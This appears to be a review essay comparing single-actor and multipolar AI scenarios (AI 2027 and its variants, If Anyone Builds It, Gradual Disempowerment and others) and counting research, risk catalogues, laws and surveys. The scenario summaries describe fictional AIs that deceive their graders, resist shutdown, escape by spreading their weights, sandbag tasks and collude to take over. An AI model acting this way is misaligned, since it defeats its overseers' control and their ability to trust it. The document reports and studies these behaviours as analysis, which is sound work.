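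In the race ending of *AI 2027*, rivalry between the United States and China helps to cause the catastrophe, but differences between their AIs hardly affect it. Without DeepCent-2, the Chinese AI, the ending would lose its arms build-up and its treaty, but people would probably still lose control. Agent-5 is on its way to becoming a trusted adviser to most senior officials by December 2027, which *AI 2027* calls probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their future. Without China, however, the committee would lose its main argument for keeping Agent-4 running, which is that DeepCent is two months behind and a pause could give it the lead.

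The speed of a takeoff does not by itself produce a single winner. AI 2027 has OpenBrain get an AI that outperforms the best human coder in March 2027 and superintelligence nine months later, in December, but says the process could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster. DeepCent is two or three months behind for most of the autumn. By Bostrom's comparison of takeoff length with the leader's head start, a nine-month takeoff could end with one power or several. In the story, DeepCent's AI survives the takeoff, and the world ends up with one power because the two AIs make a deal.

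At least three things in the story can be blamed. Training rewarded Agent-4 for appearing honest, because in most areas the graders could not tell honest answers from convincing ones. The committee was warned and voted to go on. The race made both the haste and the vote easier to defend. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a summary by the co-author Scott Alexander, puts the arms race near the centre and describes it as pushing both countries to cut corners on safety. A reader of that summary could reasonably classify *AI 2027* as a multipolar scenario, while someone who read only the last pages of the race ending would classify it as a single-actor one.

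### The slowdown ending

In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain locks the Agent-4 copies' shared memory, so they have to send one another ordinary messages in English. Researchers then question isolated copies about their earlier work. The copies all give the same simple excuse, that the research is too complicated for humans, but contradict one another when asked for details. They still want the same thing but have become worse at acting together. Whether many copies amount to one centre of power therefore depends on both their goals and how well they can communicate.

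In the AI Futures Project's slowdown ending, humans centralise control of AI development while the AI copies are being separated. The President shuts down the advanced AI projects of OpenBrain's five leading American rivals and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's total rises from 20% to 50%. A committee of ten to twenty executives and officials, including the President, controls the combined project. Some members fantasise about taking over the world. They hold back partly because they have scruples and distrust their allies, and partly because their new models reason in readable English, which makes a secret loyalty hard to hide.

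In the slowdown ending of "AI 2027", OpenBrain has Safer-4, an AI that follows its makers' intentions, by mid-2028. China's DeepCent-2, which is misaligned, secretly offers Safer-4 a deal that would betray the Chinese government. Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House, and the two AIs divide the resources of space, with the larger share going to Safer-4 and its American principals. Both sides replace their chips with ones that can run only a new AI, Consensus-1, whose overriding purpose is to enforce the deal. The AIs don't need to find every old chip, because once a large majority of chips run Consensus-1, anyone who wants to attack the other country must first win a civil war at home.

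This ending leaves two sets of goals under one enforcer, which is close to Bostrom's idea of a singleton formed by agreement. People survive and grow rich, but a very small group controls the AIs. The authors do not recommend this path, and they found it harder to write than the other ending because they were aiming for a good outcome.

### Adding rivals to the same story

By early 2026 the AI Futures Project itself doubted the assumption of one clear American leader. It published a variant, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), in which two American companies, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, start 2027 only a month behind OpenBrain, while DeepCent is more than six months behind. In the variant, which was written in a training programme for safety researchers, Agent-4 also resists being shut down. Kokotajlo admitted in a comment that Agent-4's quiet surrender had been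 a flaw in the original slowdown ending.

The three American companies become one within a year. NeuroMorph merges into Elaris in October 2027, after newspapers report that Agent-4 may be working against its makers. In November the President has most of OpenBrain's computing power sold to Elaris as well. By then Agent-4 has let Chinese hackers steal it and formed an alliance with DeepCent's AI. After the United States and China stop running it, Agent-4 spreads its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) across the internet and offers its services to governments that fear American domination, more than a dozen of which accept.

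Agent-4 now has more than a dozen nominal controllers, but they control very little, because it has learned to prevent anyone from changing its goals and refuses or quietly underperforms when a task does not suit it. The world would look highly multipolar if we counted the governments running Agent-4, but if we count by goals, there are three important AIs: Agent-4, its Chinese ally, and Elara-3, the Elaris model, which does serve its American makers.

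An Iranian drone attack on an Elaris data centre brings the crisis to its peak. Agent-4 and its ally put their chance of taking over at only about 10%, so they offer Elara-3 a bargain. The Chinese AI would get 50% of space, Agent-4 25%, and Elara-3 the remaining 25% on behalf of the United States and its allies, while people would keep the Earth. The AIs then design Consensus-1 to enforce the agreement, much as citizens who distrust one another might accept a government.

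The author expected several close rivals to have three main effects. First, companies would be more reluctant to slow down. Second, they would release powerful models earlier to raise money, which would alert the public to the danger. In the story, a NeuroMorph model causes four deaths in intensive care, which prepares the government to act later. Third, there would be a greater variety of powerful AIs, making it more likely that at least one was safe, and also that at least one was not.

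The author was surprised that the story ended so much like the slowdown ending. Two other endings, one without Consensus-1 and one in which it upheld the interests of many nations, ran into problems. The author did not know whether this reflected something about the world or a lack of imagination, since the idea of Consensus-1 came from *AI 2027*. The variant is also a poor test of what extra rivals do, because it changes more than the number of companies. It assumes that AI is more manipulative and slightly easier to align, and that the American government is more competent.

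### Four works that start elsewhere

Other well-known works of 2025 divide power differently. They are mostly arguments rather than dated forecasts, so the codes below apply to their central claims.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, it will pursue goals that nobody chose, and humanity will die. They allow for many possible builders but think the number makes little difference to the outcome. The book's extended story follows one AI, Sable, that escapes from its company. They blame methods that grow an AI through training without letting its makers understand or choose what it wants, and they call for an international halt. Competition matters in their argument because one reckless builder is enough to cause human extinction, so the halt has to cover everyone.

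*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is about states. It argues that great powers would sabotage any rival's project to build an AI that could dominate them, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by striking data centres. The paper calls this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Control of AI stays divided among several states because each can sabotage the others' attempts at a monopoly. The strategy is meant to prevent any state from gaining a decisive lead. The paper raises concerns about loss of control, but it rarely treats AIs as parties with aims of their own.

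*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose power without a takeover or a conspiracy among machines. It argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI replaces people in each of these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to human wishes, and each person or firm that resists falls behind. The scenario involves many AIs and many controllers. The harm develops slowly and could become permanent even if every system did roughly what its owner asked. The account resembles Christiano's and Critch's earlier stories, and it attributes the harm to incentives more than to any one system.

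In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise that the other three documents share. They compare AI with electricity and expect it to spread over decades, because organisations have to change before they can use it well. In their scenario, people remain in control of many different AI tools. Narayanan and Kapoor still see accidents, misuse, inequality and concentrated power as serious risks, and they warn that attempts to restrict advanced AI to a few trusted actors would concentrate power further. The scenario is multipolar on a literal definition, since it has many controllers and no dominant AI, but few people would look for it under that heading because it contains no contest among superintelligent systems.

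### Scenarios built on an axis of concentration

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios written for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. According to the Centre's online edition, the scenarios vary in whether progress is fast or gradual and whether development is concentrated under one dominant actor or spread across several competitors. Each scenario has two endings. The aim was to help policymakers choose under uncertainty, so Özcan, Juijn and colleagues did not have to pick the most likely future.

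In "The Plateau", progress slows because developers run out of good training data. In the milder of two endings, ordinary people run cheap AI tools on their own phones. In the other, "Decentralised Mayhem", an American company releases a powerful model that anyone can download. In December 2027, a research collective breaks the model's protections against misuse, and criminals use the altered copies to attack shops, logistics networks and town governments. Providers of closed models then make money selling protection. The harm comes from many people having the same tool, without anyone taking over the world or any AI needing goals of its own.

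In "Big AI", three American companies hold about 85% of the world market for advanced AI systems. In the ending "Silicon Blackmail", the European Union tries to tighten its data protection rules but gives way when the companies jointly threaten to reduce or withdraw their services. When American states propose audits of AI used for hiring and lending, the companies play the states off against one another. Elections continue, but governments avoid rules that the companies would punish. The three companies thus act as a single actor on regulation, the issue that matters most to governments.

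"Diplomacy" begins with an AI that alarms its safety testers. States and companies then agree to slow down. In one ending, a global licensing system makes AI safe but lets a few firms control the market. In the other, trust breaks down and safety becomes a subject of rivalry between great powers. The remaining scenarios cover geopolitical competition and a rapid takeoff.

Counting endings instead of documents makes multipolar outcomes look much more common. *Advanced AI* and *AI 2027* are one document each, but *Advanced AI* has ten endings and *AI 2027* has two.

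### Scenarios written in 2026

In July 2026 Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a plan in narrative form. It describes what the group thinks should happen, and the group says it is not a prediction. In the story, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan has several companies in several countries scaling up slowly under a verified agreement instead of racing in secret. The companies would disclose everything except their models' weights, so that outsiders could check their work.

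The same group therefore treats having several controllers as a source of danger in its forecast and as part of the remedy in its plan. The difference is whether the parties can verify what the others are doing. A reader who commented on the announcement doubted that this division of power would last. The reader argued that governments that believed in superintelligence would hardly leave it in private hands, and that those that did not believe in it would have no reason to make the deal.

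*Fragmented Superintelligence (FSI)* (2026), a far more obscure document, centres on sustained strategic competition among several superintelligent AIs. It gives this future a probability of 55–65% and discusses arms races and "jurisdiction shopping", the practice of moving to wherever the rules are weakest. The document appeared in March on Zenodo, a repository where anyone can post research files, so it provides little evidence of how many people take the scenario seriously.

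The choice between one power and several is itself a convention. Inoue, in *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence*, a workshop paper published in February 2026, adds a third option that Japanese AI alignment researchers have discussed since a 2017 interview with Hiroshi Yamakawa. In this "ecosystem" scenario, many kinds of AI, people, companies and other bodies depend on one another, and the network is robust in the way that a natural ecosystem can be. Inoue sorts all three with Aristotle's classification of governments, which asks how many rule and for whose benefit:

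| Scenario | Who rules | If it serves the common good | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singleton | One | Monarchy or philosopher king | Tyranny |
| Multipolar | A few | Aristocracy | Oligarchy |
| Ecosystem | Many | Polity | Mob rule |

Inoue considers the ecosystem the most promising of the three scenarios, because AIs that depend on a network have a reason to keep it stable. Much of that conclusion comes from defining the multipolar scenario by competition and the ecosystem by mutual dependence, which makes cooperation look more natural in the ecosystem. Real economies contain both competition and mutual dependence. Inoue also assumes that superintelligent systems would continue to need people, which *Gradual Disempowerment* gives reasons to doubt. Under the Alignment Forum's broad definition of "multipolar", the ecosystem would be one kind of multipolar world.

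The paper is still useful evidence about how to categorize scenarios. A survey of the Japanese discussion that used only single-actor and multipolar categories would have to count the ecosystem as multipolar, and would lose the distinction its supporters care about most. Inoue, an independent researcher, acknowledges that the ecosystem idea comes from sources without peer review and points out that Bostrom's two scenarios come mainly from a book.

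### The codes side by side

| Scenario | AI systems that matter | Controlling actors | Speed | What goes wrong | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, race ending | Several, then 2, then 1 | Several companies and two states, then nobody | 9 months | AIs make a deal and kill humanity | Training methods, the vote, the race |
| AI Futures Project, slowdown ending | 2, then 1 enforcer | A committee and China, then mainly the committee | About 13 months | A tiny circle holds power | The race, haste in China |
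| AI Futures Project, variant with close rivals | 3, then 1 enforcer | Three companies and many states, then mainly the US | Fast | People lose three-quarters of space | An escaped AI, national rivalry |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | 1 | Many possible builders | Fast enough to prevent a second try | Extinction | Training methods, whoever builds it |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Several national projects | A few great powers | Possibly fast | A bid for monopoly, war, loss of control | Rivalry without deterrence |
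| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Many | Many | Slow | People lose influence for good | Incentives across society |
| *AI as Normal Technology* | Many tools | Many | Decades | Accidents, misuse, inequality | Ordinary human and institutional failures |
| Özcan and colleagues, "Decentralised Mayhem" | Many copies of one model | Anyone who downloads it | Gradual | Cybercrime and loss of trust | Open release, weak defences |
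| Özcan and colleagues, "Silicon Blackmail" | A few product families | Three companies | Gradual | Companies can veto laws | Dependence on an oligopoly |
| AI Futures Project, *AI 2040* | Several | Several companies, two main states | Delayed to 2040 | The plan aims to avoid loss of control | A race without verification |

Almost every row has several controllers at the start. If "multipolar" means that rival companies or states affect the story, these documents do not neglect multipolarity. *AI 2027* and its variant would both count as multipolar, and even Yudkowsky and Soares need more than one possible builder to explain why a single careful company cannot solve the problem.

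Far fewer of the detailed stories about superintelligence meet the stricter test of still having several powers at the end. In both endings of *AI 2027* and in the variant, competition eventually gives way to a single enforcer. Lasting multipolarity appears mostly where AI is slower or weaker, as in the scenarios of Narayanan and Kapoor and of the Centre for Future Generations, or where harm builds up gradually. Detailed accounts of a stable world with many superintelligent AIs that have different goals are hard to find in this group. *Fragmented Superintelligence* attempts to provide one.

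### Readers, and the limits of a chosen set

*AI 2027* reached people far outside AI safety. Douthat (2025) interviewed Kokotajlo for the New York Times six weeks after publication, in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a later interview with him, wrote that millions had read the scenario, including Vice President JD Vance. They did not explain how they got the figure, which may include people who opened the long web page but did not finish it. They also summarized the endings as extinction or an irreversible concentration of power caused by superintelligent AI. This is accurate but omits the second AI and the bargain. Someone who knows the story only from such a summary would probably remember a single dominant AI.

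*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose main story has a single AI, became a New York Times bestseller, but book sales can't easily be compared with page views. Attention from officials is just as hard to interpret, since a politician who has read *AI 2027* may have come away fearing rogue AI or determined to beat China.

The table is a selection of prominent documents, some of them included to fill a gap, so it can't be used to estimate the share of multipolar scenarios in the whole literature. The documents are also not independent of one another. The AI Futures Project produced three of them, and its variant borrowed a central device from *AI 2027*. The Centre for Future Generations exchanged informal feedback with the *AI 2027* team while writing its own scenarios. Five more narratives from the same circle would therefore not add five separate judgements about how AI will divide power.

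## Counts of research papers and policy documents

Between 2024 and 2026, several groups sorted large collections of papers or laws by subject and counted the items in each category. Most had a category for risks from interactions between AI systems, but none had one for multipolar scenarios. Their counts therefore measure attention to multi-agent safety and are only indirect evidence of attention to who will hold power.

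### Papers at the leading machine learning conferences

The largest count covers the 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine learning conferences, accepted from 2019 to 2026, excluding NeurIPS 2026. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, sorted each paper by its title and abstract into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, under AI safety and gave each of those one of 17 labels.

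| Label | What the research does | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Works out what happens inside a model | 657 | 28.2% |
| Alignment training | Trains models to behave as intended | 457 | 19.6% |
| Adversarial robustness | Makes models resist inputs designed to cause errors | 298 | 12.8% |
| Red-teaming | Attacks models to find their faults | 286 | 12.3% |
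| Safeguards | Adds filters and other protections | 199 | 8.5% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervises AI on tasks that people can't easily judge | 164 | 7.0% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Tests for abilities that could cause great harm | 55 | 2.4% |
| Monitoring | Watches running systems for misbehaviour | 53 | 2.3% |
| Multi-agent safety | Studies harms from interactions between AI systems | 45 | 1.9% |
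| Scheming and deception | Studies AI that hides its aims | 34 | 1.5% |
| Agent foundations | Develops mathematical theories of agents | 27 | 1.2% |
| Policy and governance | Studies rules for AI | 26 | 1.1% |
| Control | Limits the damage a misaligned model can do | 9 | 0.4% |
| Strategy and forecasting | Studies how AI may develop | 8 | 0.3% |
| Three others | Model organisms, biological risk, AI welfare | 10 | 0.4% |

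Multi-agent safety has one paper for every 15 on interpretability, but it still ranks ninth of the 17 labels. Six subjects account for 89% of the safety papers. The rest are small, including those closest to the classic story of one AI that hides its aims and escapes control. Scheming and deception, control, and model organisms (simple models deliberately built to misbehave) together have 48 papers, almost the same number as multi-agent safety. Many papers on alignment training and oversight could also help prevent such an escape, but many papers outside the multi-agent safety label could also make interactions between AIs safer.

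The number of safety papers grew from 9 in 2019, or 0.3% of all accepted papers, to 999 in 2026, or 8.3%. About 91% of the safety papers date from 2024 or later, so papers from before language-model agents became common do little to lower the multi-agent share. Even if all 45 multi-agent papers came from those last three years, they would make up only 2.1% of the safety papers from those years. If all 45 came from 2026, which is very unlikely, they would make up 4.5% of that year's safety papers. The subject may be growing quickly, but it was still a small part of the safety work at these conferences in 2026.

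The labels are less certain than the totals. Each paper has a single label, so the 17 figures add up to 2,328. A paper about several agents that collude to deceive a monitor could reasonably go under multi-agent safety, monitoring, or scheming and deception, but it counts toward only one. The model also labeled papers from their abstracts, which may not mention that an experiment used several agents.

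These counts depend heavily on the classification scheme. *Whose Safety?* (2026) sorted safety papers from 2020 to 2025 into broader groups. Interpretability and related work on understanding models fell from 55.9% of the papers to 32.5%, while a combined group for robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling rose from 18% to 60%. The count of the three conferences shows the reverse order, with adversarial robustness the largest subject from 2020 to 2022 and interpretability overtaking it in 2023. The two projects used different conferences and category boundaries, and there were few safety papers in the early years. Since the results differ even on which large subject replaced which, a category of 45 papers could easily double or halve under another scheme.

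The counts also depend on the choice of conferences. According to *Whose Safety?*, almost half of the ethics papers at NeurIPS and ICML concern privacy, whereas those at FAccT and AIES, two conferences on AI and society, are spread across governance, participation and accountability. The main count covers three conferences and leaves out AAMAS, a large conference on multi-agent systems. It also leaves out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, where much AI safety research appears. Dated narratives such as *AI 2027* rarely appear at machine learning conferences, which helps explain why strategy and forecasting has only eight papers in eight years.

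### What the leading companies published

The companies that build the most capable models have an unusual influence on safety research. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counts safety papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. The papers came from the companies' websites and from a preprint server, which was searched for papers with safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the three companies. The report sorts the 80 relevant papers into eleven categories, placing each in the one that fits best. Better use of human feedback had 31 papers and interpretability had 19, while multi-agent safety and control had none.

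Delaney and colleagues warned that the count of zero understated what the companies were doing. DeepMind researchers had helped to develop Melting Pot, a set of simulated environments that test whether agents cooperate, and had contributed to studies of social norms among agents. The search missed these papers, in some cases because the first author worked elsewhere or DeepMind's website did not link to the paper. A title such as "Melting Pot 2.0" also contains none of the search terms. DeepMind had a "Game Theory and Multi-Agent" team as well, which did not describe its work as safety research. The companies may also have left other work unpublished.

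The rule of one category per paper affected this count as well. Delaney and colleagues put "debate", in which two AIs criticise each other's arguments before a human judge, under human feedback. But they also pointed out that collusion between the AIs would defeat such methods, which makes it a multi-agent problem by their own definition.

A zero out of 80 is also less striking than it looks. Suppose that each company paper had the same chance of being about multi-agent safety as a safety paper at the three conferences, about 1.93%. The expected number of such papers would be one or two, and the chance of finding none would be

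(1 − 0.0193)⁸⁰ ≈ 0.21.

A count of zero would occur about one time in five even if the companies published on multi-agent safety at the same rate as other researchers. The count is good evidence that the topic was not a major part of the companies' published safety work, but weak evidence that they did less work on it than other researchers.

No one has repeated the exercise with the same method. The nearest substitute for the following period is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), which covers the year to 30 November 2025 and lists selected outputs for each company, including 13 for OpenAI, 14 for Google DeepMind and 21 for Anthropic. Google DeepMind's 14 titles cover topics such as interpretability, a model's written reasoning and whether models resist being shut down, and none concerns interactions between AI systems. The OpenAI and Anthropic selections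 also tend to concern the behaviour and inner workings of one model at a time. The selected output closest to interactions between AI systems is a Meta paper on training agents jointly so that they collaborate for safety.

By spring 2026 there was at least one more direct study. In an experiment published that April and co-written by a contributor to Anthropic's earlier safety papers, teams of AI models worked on 12 tasks in a simulated consultancy and a simulated software team. The models were individually aligned, meaning that they behaved as their developers intended. The teams found more useful solutions than single models did, but they also behaved in more misaligned ways. This finding is of interest to any company that sells teams of agents, but it has little bearing on a multipolar world, since every agent in a consultancy works for the same firm.

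Researchers at companies also join projects that other organisations lead. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which announced the 2025 survey by Hammond and colleagues, mentions co-authors from industry. The foundation's staff led the survey, so a search by first author would not have attributed it to any company.

### Multi-agent research under other headings

Arb Research also offers a hand-checked count that includes blog posts. According to its *Methodology*, the team collected more than 3,000 links from preprints, forums, newsletters and researchers' publication lists. A language model filtered the links, and people reviewed those that remained and kept between 700 and 800. The 2025 edition was the first with a section for research that starts from many agents.

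The *Multi-agent first* section of Arb Research's review lists 62 papers under six research agendas, but only two of the agendas are about aligning several AIs. One covers theory, mostly from game theory, and the other covers tools for testing and auditing groups of AIs. Each has 12 papers. The other 38 papers cover subjects such as the variety of human values and the social roles AI might fill. The 24 papers on several AIs make up about 3% of the review's links, and all 62 make up about 8%. Both shares are approximate because the links include organisations and posts as well as papers, and one item can appear in several places. For comparison, the review lists 183 papers on evaluations, of which 57 describe attacks on current models and 7 concern scheming.

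There is a larger literature in computer security. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on groups of language-model agents, cites 17 earlier surveys and similar overviews of agent security, seven of them about multi-agent systems. Seven overviews imply many more underlying papers than 45. *SoK* is organised around attacks that cross from an agent working for one person or organisation to agents working for another, so it is relevant to a world with many controllers, but someone counting safety papers might well leave it out as ordinary security research.

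Engineers who test AI agents before use also give the subject much more attention. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) reviews 262 papers on checking that agents work properly, of which 47 (18%) are mainly about multi-agent systems. Most rely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. None uses an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. The review puts 61 papers in a separate "safety" category, so it does not count the 47 multi-agent papers as safety papers.

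Much of this research concerns ordinary business software and does not address who will hold power. Papers on competition between developers or states come closer to that question, and one comparison suggests that they are more common than papers on interactions between AIs. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) looked for themes on which research on AI safety and research on AI ethics engage with each other. The rarest theme, with six papers, was that a group of individually safe systems is not necessarily safe. About 14% to 16% of the papers in each of the study's groups discussed how racing gives developers a reason to neglect safety. Those papers mostly agreed that competition weakens precautions, but disagreed about whether states and companies could credibly promise to cooperate. The figures apply only to papers that engage with the other field, but they suggest that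 counts based on multi-agent labels miss a substantial discussion of rivalry among the people who control AI.

### How the denominator changes the share

The 45 conference papers can support very different statements about neglect:

| Group of papers | Size of group | Share on multi-agent safety |
|---|---|---|
| All papers accepted at the three conferences | 55,794 | 0.08% |
| All safety papers | 2,328 | 1.9% |
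| Safety papers outside the six largest subjects | 267 | 17% |
| Papers on multi-agent safety, scheming and deception, control, or model organisms | 93 | 48% |

The first share is multi-agent safety's portion of all machine learning research, and almost any safety subject would make up a tiny portion. The second is the right one for deciding how to divide effort within AI safety. The last compares groups of AIs with one AI that works against its makers, which is closer to the contrast between multipolar and single-actor scenarios. The match is still only rough, because a deceptive model could be one of many rivals, and the agents in a multi-agent paper could all belong to one company.

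The numerator is just as flexible. If 5% of the other 2,283 safety papers also deal seriously with interactions between AIs but under a different label, counting them would add 114 papers and raise the share from 1.9% to 6.8%. Adding 200 papers on multi-agent security to the safety literature would instead increase both the numerator and the denominator, making the share 245 out of 2,528, or 9.7%. Both the 5% and the 200 are hypothetical but not far-fetched, and either would change the impression given by the original count.

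There is no category for papers about a single dominant superintelligence, and changing the denominator does not fix this. The other 2,283 safety papers cannot be counted as single-actor papers, because studying one model does not imply a forecast that one will dominate. Comparing the two kinds of scenario would require reading papers for their assumptions about power and excluding the majority, which make none.

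### Catalogues of AI risks

Researchers also publish lists of ways AI could cause harm. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collected these lists and coded every risk in them by type. The first version, from August 2024, contained about 770 risks from 43 documents. It had 23 types of risk, according to Paris Peace Forum's *MIT AI Risk Repository* (2025), and none was for multi-agent risks. The team added or changed types when new risks did not fit the existing ones, and by the spring of 2025 it had added a 24th, "multi-agent risks", which covers conflict and collusion between AI systems and failures that spread from one system to another.

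In the version with 1,612 risks from 65 documents, four types bear on the distribution of power:

| Type of risk | Share of risks | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals | 7% | 48% |
| Concentration of power and unfair distribution of benefits | 4% | 41% |
| Multi-agent risks | 3% | 5% |
| Competition between developers or states | 1% | 21% |

Multi-agent risks make up three times as large a share of the listed risks as competition does (first column), but they appear in only about a quarter as many documents (second column). This is because a few documents describe them in great detail. About three of the 65 documents (5%) cover multi-agent risks, and together they list about 48 of the 1,612 risks (3%), or some 16 each. Competition appears in about 14 documents, usually as a single entry. Long lists strongly affect the first column. The nine documents that the team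 added in April 2025 contributed about 600 risks, or 67 each, compared with about 18 each for the original 43. The share of documents is therefore a better guide to how many authors think of a risk at all. By that measure, very few had thought of multi-agent risks, and about ten times as many had written about AI that pursues its own goals.

The figures have probably shifted a little since then, because the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) announced nine more documents in December 2025. At least two of them discuss multi-agent risks: a research agenda on language models that includes failures among several agents, and a taxonomy by Chin. Chin remarks that people commonly look at AI risks from the perspective of one independent tool or agent. Chin gives no count for this, but the repository's share of documents on multi-agent risks is consistent with it.

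None of the 24 types is limited to single-actor scenarios. "AI pursuing its own goals" could describe one AI that takes over or many that each do some damage. The type for concentrated power ranges from companies that keep most of the profits to a group that rules through its control of AI. Nearly half of the documents mention misaligned goals, but this figure doesn't show how many describe a single dominant AI.

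### Laws and policy documents

Legislators and regulators wrote even less about multi-agent risks, at least in the United States. AGORA is an archive of AI laws, regulations, standards and similar documents kept by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes a pilot study in which researchers from CSET and MIT had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate how well more than 950 of these documents covered each type of risk in the MIT repository. Multi-agent risks were among the three least covered types, along with AI welfare and the loss of economic and cultural value of human work. Security weaknesses in AI systems and a lack of transparency were among the most covered.

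The team later extended the analysis to about 1,000 documents, and multi-agent risks stayed near the bottom. The MIT AI Risk Initiative lists concentration of power, the category most relevant to a company or government that dominates through AI, among the five least covered types in the larger set. Legislators wrote far more about privacy and unreliable systems than about either many interacting AIs or one dominant actor.

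The ranking depends on a lightly tested method. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map*, which uses AGORA as it stood on 23 March 2026, chose Claude after comparing five language models with six human reviewers on only six documents. Recognition of multi-agent risks was therefore tested on six documents at most. The *Map* says that systematic validation is still under way. At least one known error would tend to hide gaps in coverage, because the models sometimes credited a document with covering a risk when it only contained general language about governance. The rating for "governance failure" was so unreliable that the *Map* tells readers to disregard that risk type's high position.

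Most of the documents are US federal documents in English, and many are proposals that never became law. Each document counts once, whether it is a short bill that failed or a long statute that thousands of companies must obey. A general duty to test AI products could also apply to groups of agents without mentioning them. The ranking shows which risks the documents cover, and a risk that few researchers have described is unlikely to appear in many bills.

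Some policy bodies outside the United States have begun to cover the subject. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) has a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents, and "Multi-Agent Stability" is one of its ten principles. Reid and colleagues' 2026 report for the Australian government is entirely about multi-agent systems. Both documents offer guidance and impose no legal duties. Even rapid growth in such guidance would barely change a ranking based mostly on American bills and laws.

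## What expert surveys say about likelihood and priority

Paper counts show what researchers have worked on, which may differ from what they expect to happen or think others should study. Surveys can measure those opinions directly. In 2020, a group of researchers estimated how likely different AI catastrophes were. A smaller group rated research topics in early 2025, and later that year a larger panel judged how much harm 24 kinds of risk might do by 2030. No respondent had to say whether one actor or many will end up holding power, so their views on polarity have to be inferred from the options the organisers gave them.

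### Five routes to catastrophe, 2020

Of the three surveys, only *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) compared a catastrophe caused by one AI with one caused by several. It went out in August 2020 to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, most of them at organisations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Open Philanthropy and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Seventy-five replied (56%), a good response rate for a survey of experts. The respondents came from a small community, though, and many had probably read the same few founding texts.

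Respondents had to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had already happened. The definition was wide. It included human extinction, but also a future in which humanity survives, makes poor use of AI and falls permanently and drastically short of what it could have achieved. Respondents then gave a probability to each of five scenarios and to "other scenarios":

- **"Superintelligence".** A single AI with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable of dominating the world completely. The future then contains very little of what people value.
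- **"What failure looks like", part 2.** Developers accidentally train several AIs to seek influence. Once these are capable enough they fail catastrophically, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future.
- **"What failure looks like", part 1.** AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the goals people actually care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence.
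- **War.** Developments in AI lead to or worsen a war between humans, who destroy their own future with AI-enabled, nuclear or other weapons.
- **Misuse.** One or more actors deliberately use AI in a way that causes the catastrophe, outside a war of that kind.

The five options can't be sorted cleanly into single-actor and multipolar scenarios. Only "Superintelligence" requires a single dominant AI, and only part 2 of "What failure looks like" explicitly requires several AIs with their own aims. A war needs at least two human sides but could involve any number of AI systems. Misuse could come from one dictator or many criminals.

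The median probability was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other scenarios". The researchers as a group thought a takeover by one AI about as likely as a failure involving several, but individual answers varied widely. A quarter of the answers for "Superintelligence" were at 5% or below and a quarter were at 20% or above, and for every scenario at least one person gave 70% or more. The median confidence rating was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die).

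Subtracting the "Superintelligence" median from 100% does not give the chance of a multipolar catastrophe, because the remainder includes misuse by a single actor and the unspecified "other scenarios", some of which nobody had described in public. The six medians also add up to less than 100% (between 70% and 82.5%), because a few very high answers raise a mean but hardly move a median. The means were 15% to 18% for the five scenarios and 25% for "other scenarios".

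The probabilities are also conditional on an AI catastrophe occurring. A researcher who thought there was a 10% chance of one, and gave "Superintelligence" 12% of that, would put that scenario's overall chance at 1.2%. The survey left out good outcomes, such as a well-run singleton or a lasting peace among many AI powers, so its results don't show which arrangement of power researchers expected if things went well.

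Of the respondents, 69% also reported having lowered their probability for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field. Clarke and colleagues warned against reading this as a loss of belief in fast takeoff, since respondents might have come to think that some other catastrophe would happen first. Almost all the other scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. If a researcher in 2015 knew of one detailed scenario and gave it 60%, that figure would probably fall once four other plausible scenarios appeared, because the probabilities must add up to 100%. This could happen even if the researcher found the first scenario as believable as before.

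The description of "Superintelligence" also combined several claims: one AI, hostile goals, a quick rise and complete domination. Someone who still expected a single winner, but only after a takeoff lasting years, would have had good reason to lower their estimate. The 69% figure suggests that by 2020 the field no longer relied on a single catastrophe scenario, but it is much weaker evidence that the field had come to expect many powers instead of one.

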